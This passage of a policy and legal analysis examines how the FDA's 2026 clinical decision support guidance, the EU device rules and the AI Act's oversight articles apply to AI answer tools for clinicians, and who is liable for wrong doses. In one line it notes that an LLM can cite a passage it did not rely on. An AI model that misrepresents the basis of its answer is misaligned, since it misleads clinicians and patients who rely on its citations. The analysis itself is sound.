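- how the developer built and tested it, in plain language, including the data and the results of validation studies
- the facts about this patient that it used, and anything missing or unexpected in them.

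Developers can use another approach if it also lets clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA advises developers to identify sources, including the date or version of any guideline, and to put the information that matters most for the decision first. A long list of equally prominent references fits poorly with that last point.

Two of the agency's examples show how much detail it expects. Both are programs that rank approved treatments using a database of clinical studies. The first, for cancer, is exempt. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient, and warnings from the current drug label. The second, for depression, is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. By the same reasoning, an AI answer tool might fall short if its citations lead to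 articles the clinician can't open. Showing the label's warnings would also reveal some omissions in the tool's answers.

The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It therefore treats a sepsis alarm as a device. The agency links this rule to automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations. Its guidance supports that claim with one paper, from a 2004 aerospace conference. A senator had asked the agency, in the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), what evidence on automation bias it had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients.

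Better evidence now exists that clinicians follow wrong AI advice, but it doesn't show that time pressure is the main cause. Physicians in the CORA study had to assess every cited passage and still accepted many wrong answers. That result casts doubt on the FDA's assumption, in its rule, that a clinician with enough time can properly review the basis for the advice.

### The 2026 revision

The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction later that month. The guidance replaces a 2022 version that critics thought too strict. They argued that the FDA had imposed conditions that were not in the statute, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

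Lawyers disagree about how much the updates changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first.

Software that gives a specific treatment instruction fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In that case, an AI answer tool can recommend one antibiotic without adding unsuitable alternatives to make a list. The software is still legally a device, however, and the FDA could change its enforcement policy.

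### A cited answer about a dose

Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI tool for the dose of a heart medicine in a patient with reduced kidney function. The FDA's closest example of exempt software is software that gives professionals recommendations on a prescription drug that match its current approved label. The agency says this software should display its source prominently and give users a way to get up-to-date information, such as a link to DailyMed, a US government database of drug labels.

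Small changes to the request can change the result. The table applies the FDA's criteria and examples to five versions.

| Request and answer | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist gets the label's dosing options, with a link to the label | Exempt, if the tool also explains its basis | Matches the drug-label example |
| A pharmacist gets one dose and no alternatives | Probably no enforcement if only that dose is appropriate | The FDA's policy on single options |
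| A doctor uploads a heart trace and asks whether to change the dose | Device | The software analyses a pattern |
| An emergency doctor asks whether to give the antidote for suspected digoxin poisoning | Device | Urgent decision and a specific instruction |
| A patient asks how much insulin to take before a meal | Device | The user is not a professional, and the decision is urgent |

None of the criteria directly tests whether the dose is right. The exemption applies to a software function and its intended purpose, so an occasional wrong dose would probably not turn an exempt tool into a device. The pharmacist may be the first person to check the dose.

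The FDA wrote its criteria for software with defined functions, but an AI answer tool could receive all five requests in one afternoon. Its developer could block images and state that the tool is not for emergencies, but it is unclear whether that statement would be enough if emergency physicians use the tool at work. General chatbots raise a further problem because the law defines a device by its intended use, and their makers offer them for almost every purpose.

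"Basis" can also be read in two ways. On a lenient reading, a tool shows the basis of its answer by linking each claim to a passage that supports it. On a stricter reading, the clinician must also be able to see how the software got from the passage and the patient's details to the recommendation. The FDA wants clinicians to understand how the logic was applied to the patient, which favours the stricter reading. An LLM may not meet that standard, because it can cite a passage it did not rely on.

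In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), Evans and Ossorio asked whether Congress had set a workable standard and whether software could provide explanations that a doctor can understand. The 2026 guidance does not answer these questions for LLMs. It mentions AI only once, as "AI/ML techniques" in a list of methods that a developer might describe.

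### The European route

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software whose advice a clinician can check. Under its Medical Devices Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating a patient. This definition generally covers a program that recommends a dose for a particular patient, but not one that only searches for articles. An AI answer tool can do both, so whether it counts as a device depends heavily on what its manufacturer says it is for.

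Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. Most AI devices that need a notified body are also high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026). MDCG 2025-6 is official guidance on how the AI Act and EU medical device law fit together, which the European Commission announced in *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). The guidance predates the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

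The AI Act calls a tool's developer the provider. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the tool professionally under its own authority, such as a hospital or a doctor in private practice. The table gives the dates from the amended law.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since July 2026 |
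| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design for human oversight | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversight, monitoring and logs | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for those uses and a year later for devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities.

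The Omnibus also weakened Article 4. Hospitals previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones. Even a large hospital, however, could comply by running an introductory course that never tests whether doctors can spot a wrong answer. But no randomised comparison has yet shown that a course improves error-catching, so a stricter duty might have produced more certificates without making patients safer.

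### Oversight under Articles 14 and 26

The Digital Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act unchanged. Article 14 (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and decide to disregard it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations.

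Making doctors aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much, is a modest goal. A reminder banner might help, but a doctor who knows about the bias can still miss a wrong dose. A regulator could read the broader requirement for effective oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act more strictly and ask for tests of whether doctors catch wrong AI answers. The article doesn't specify such a test or a passing score.

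Under Article 26, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If regulators treat time as part of "support", this could help clinicians who have the skill to check answers but not the time. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system endangers patients.

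The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months, but patients often sue much later. The Act also doesn't specify in detail what a medical tool's log must contain, so a hospital could keep its logs and still have no record of the passages a doctor saw. If a doctor signs up for a free tool without telling the hospital, it may be unclear whether the doctor or the hospital is the deployer, and the company that provides the tool will probably hold the logs.

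Three provisions could further limit or delay these duties:

- By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already protects patients at least as well as the AI Act, and can then limit overlapping requirements. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26.
- A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, but the Omnibus does not address that case.
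- Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. This may include tools for some public hospitals.

### When a clinician follows a wrong answer

Device law and the AI Act mostly govern products before anyone is hurt. Compensation depends on negligence and product liability law, which vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent professional would have in the same situation. A citation can help to show that the clinician acted reasonably, but it is not a defence in itself. A doctor who opened the source and found the dose stated there has a stronger case than one who saw only a reference number. If the doctor didn't open the source, the patient's lawyer can argue that following the link would have revealed the error in a minute.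 A tool that makes its answers easier to check may therefore expose the clinician to more blame for not checking.

A patient can also sue a clinician for rejecting a correct AI answer. Suppose a tool warns that two drugs together can cause bleeding, the doctor ignores the warning and the patient bleeds. If competent doctors would have avoided the combination, the doctor is at fault with or without the AI warning, but a saved record of the warning makes the case harder to defend. If the doctor had instead refused an unusual treatment that the tool recommended and that later proved effective, the doctor could argue that most colleagues would have refused it too. These rules give clinicians a reason to accept AI advice when it matches standard practice and to be wary of it otherwise.

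A hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence, and for its own negligence if it chose a tool carelessly or ignored known faults. An audit that finds many wrong doses would help protect patients, but it would also become evidence against a hospital that did nothing about the errors.

### When the company may be liable

A patient could also sue the company, claiming that the tool was defective. The company might reply that it supplied information, not a defective product. Courts do not appear to have settled this question for AI answer tools, and two of the closest decisions concern printed advice.

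In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 US case, two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable because product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, a reader had followed the paper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

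An AI answer tool is not much like a newspaper, even though the newspaper's error resembles a wrong dose. The tool generates a new answer to a question about one patient, and an engineer can trace some of its errors to a faulty search or a design choice. The American court contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Patients would probably argue that an AI answer is like a chart, and companies that it is like a book.

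A new EU Product Liability Directive expressly covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Companies will not be able to use contract terms to exclude their liability under it to injured people. However, its preamble still does not treat information as a product, so the argument over faulty answers may continue.

American companies could also defend themselves with the learned intermediary doctrine. Courts developed it for prescription drugs, where a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A company could argue that it warned the clinician that answers might be wrong. This argument is less convincing if the company knew of a specific fault, such as a tendency to misread dosing tables, but gave only a general warning.

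The exemption from device regulation also puts companies at a legal disadvantage. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. The maker of an exempt tool cannot use that defence because the tool has had no such review.

Terms of use that leave the judgement to the professional, as OpenEvidence's do, can strengthen the company's position. They may limit what a clinician who accepts them can recover from the company, but a patient usually hasn't agreed to them and so isn't bound by them. A hospital that buys a tool can negotiate over who pays for claims, while a doctor who signs up alone usually accepts the terms offered.

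### Whether the clinician should carry the responsibility

The Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians responsible for their use of AI, with good reason. The clinician has examined the patient, can ask further questions and chose to consult the tool. If clinicians could shift responsibility to the software, they would have less reason to check it, and a patient might find the doctor and the company blaming each other.

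The opposing view is that it is unfair to hold clinicians responsible for harm they had no realistic chance to prevent. No clinician has time to open every reference, and clinicians often don't know a tool's error rate or when its model last changed. The company can see errors across millions of questions and correct a fault once for all users, so making it pay for some of the harm would put pressure on the party best able to prevent it.

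An old formula from negligence law helps to show where each view is stronger. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. With the invented figures used earlier for ten-minute checks, *P* is about 3.2%. If a clinician's time costs $200 an hour, *B* is about $33. The check is then worthwhile if the average error would cause more than about $1,050 of harm. A dangerous dose of a heart medicine easily passes that threshold, but a misstated minor side effect usually doesn't.

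On this reasoning, a clinician can fairly be blamed for not looking up a high-risk dose, but not for leaving routine references unopened. The case for holding the company responsible is strongest when the clinician made a sensible check that didn't catch the error, for example because the cited passage appeared to confirm the wrong answer.

In medical cases, though, courts rely heavily on expert witnesses to describe what competent clinicians normally do, and rarely decide by calculation. If few clinicians open the sources, an expert could truthfully testify that accepting a cited answer unchecked is normal practice, and courts could lower the legal standard to match. Professional bodies could make this less likely by stating which answers always need an independent check, such as doses of high-risk drugs.
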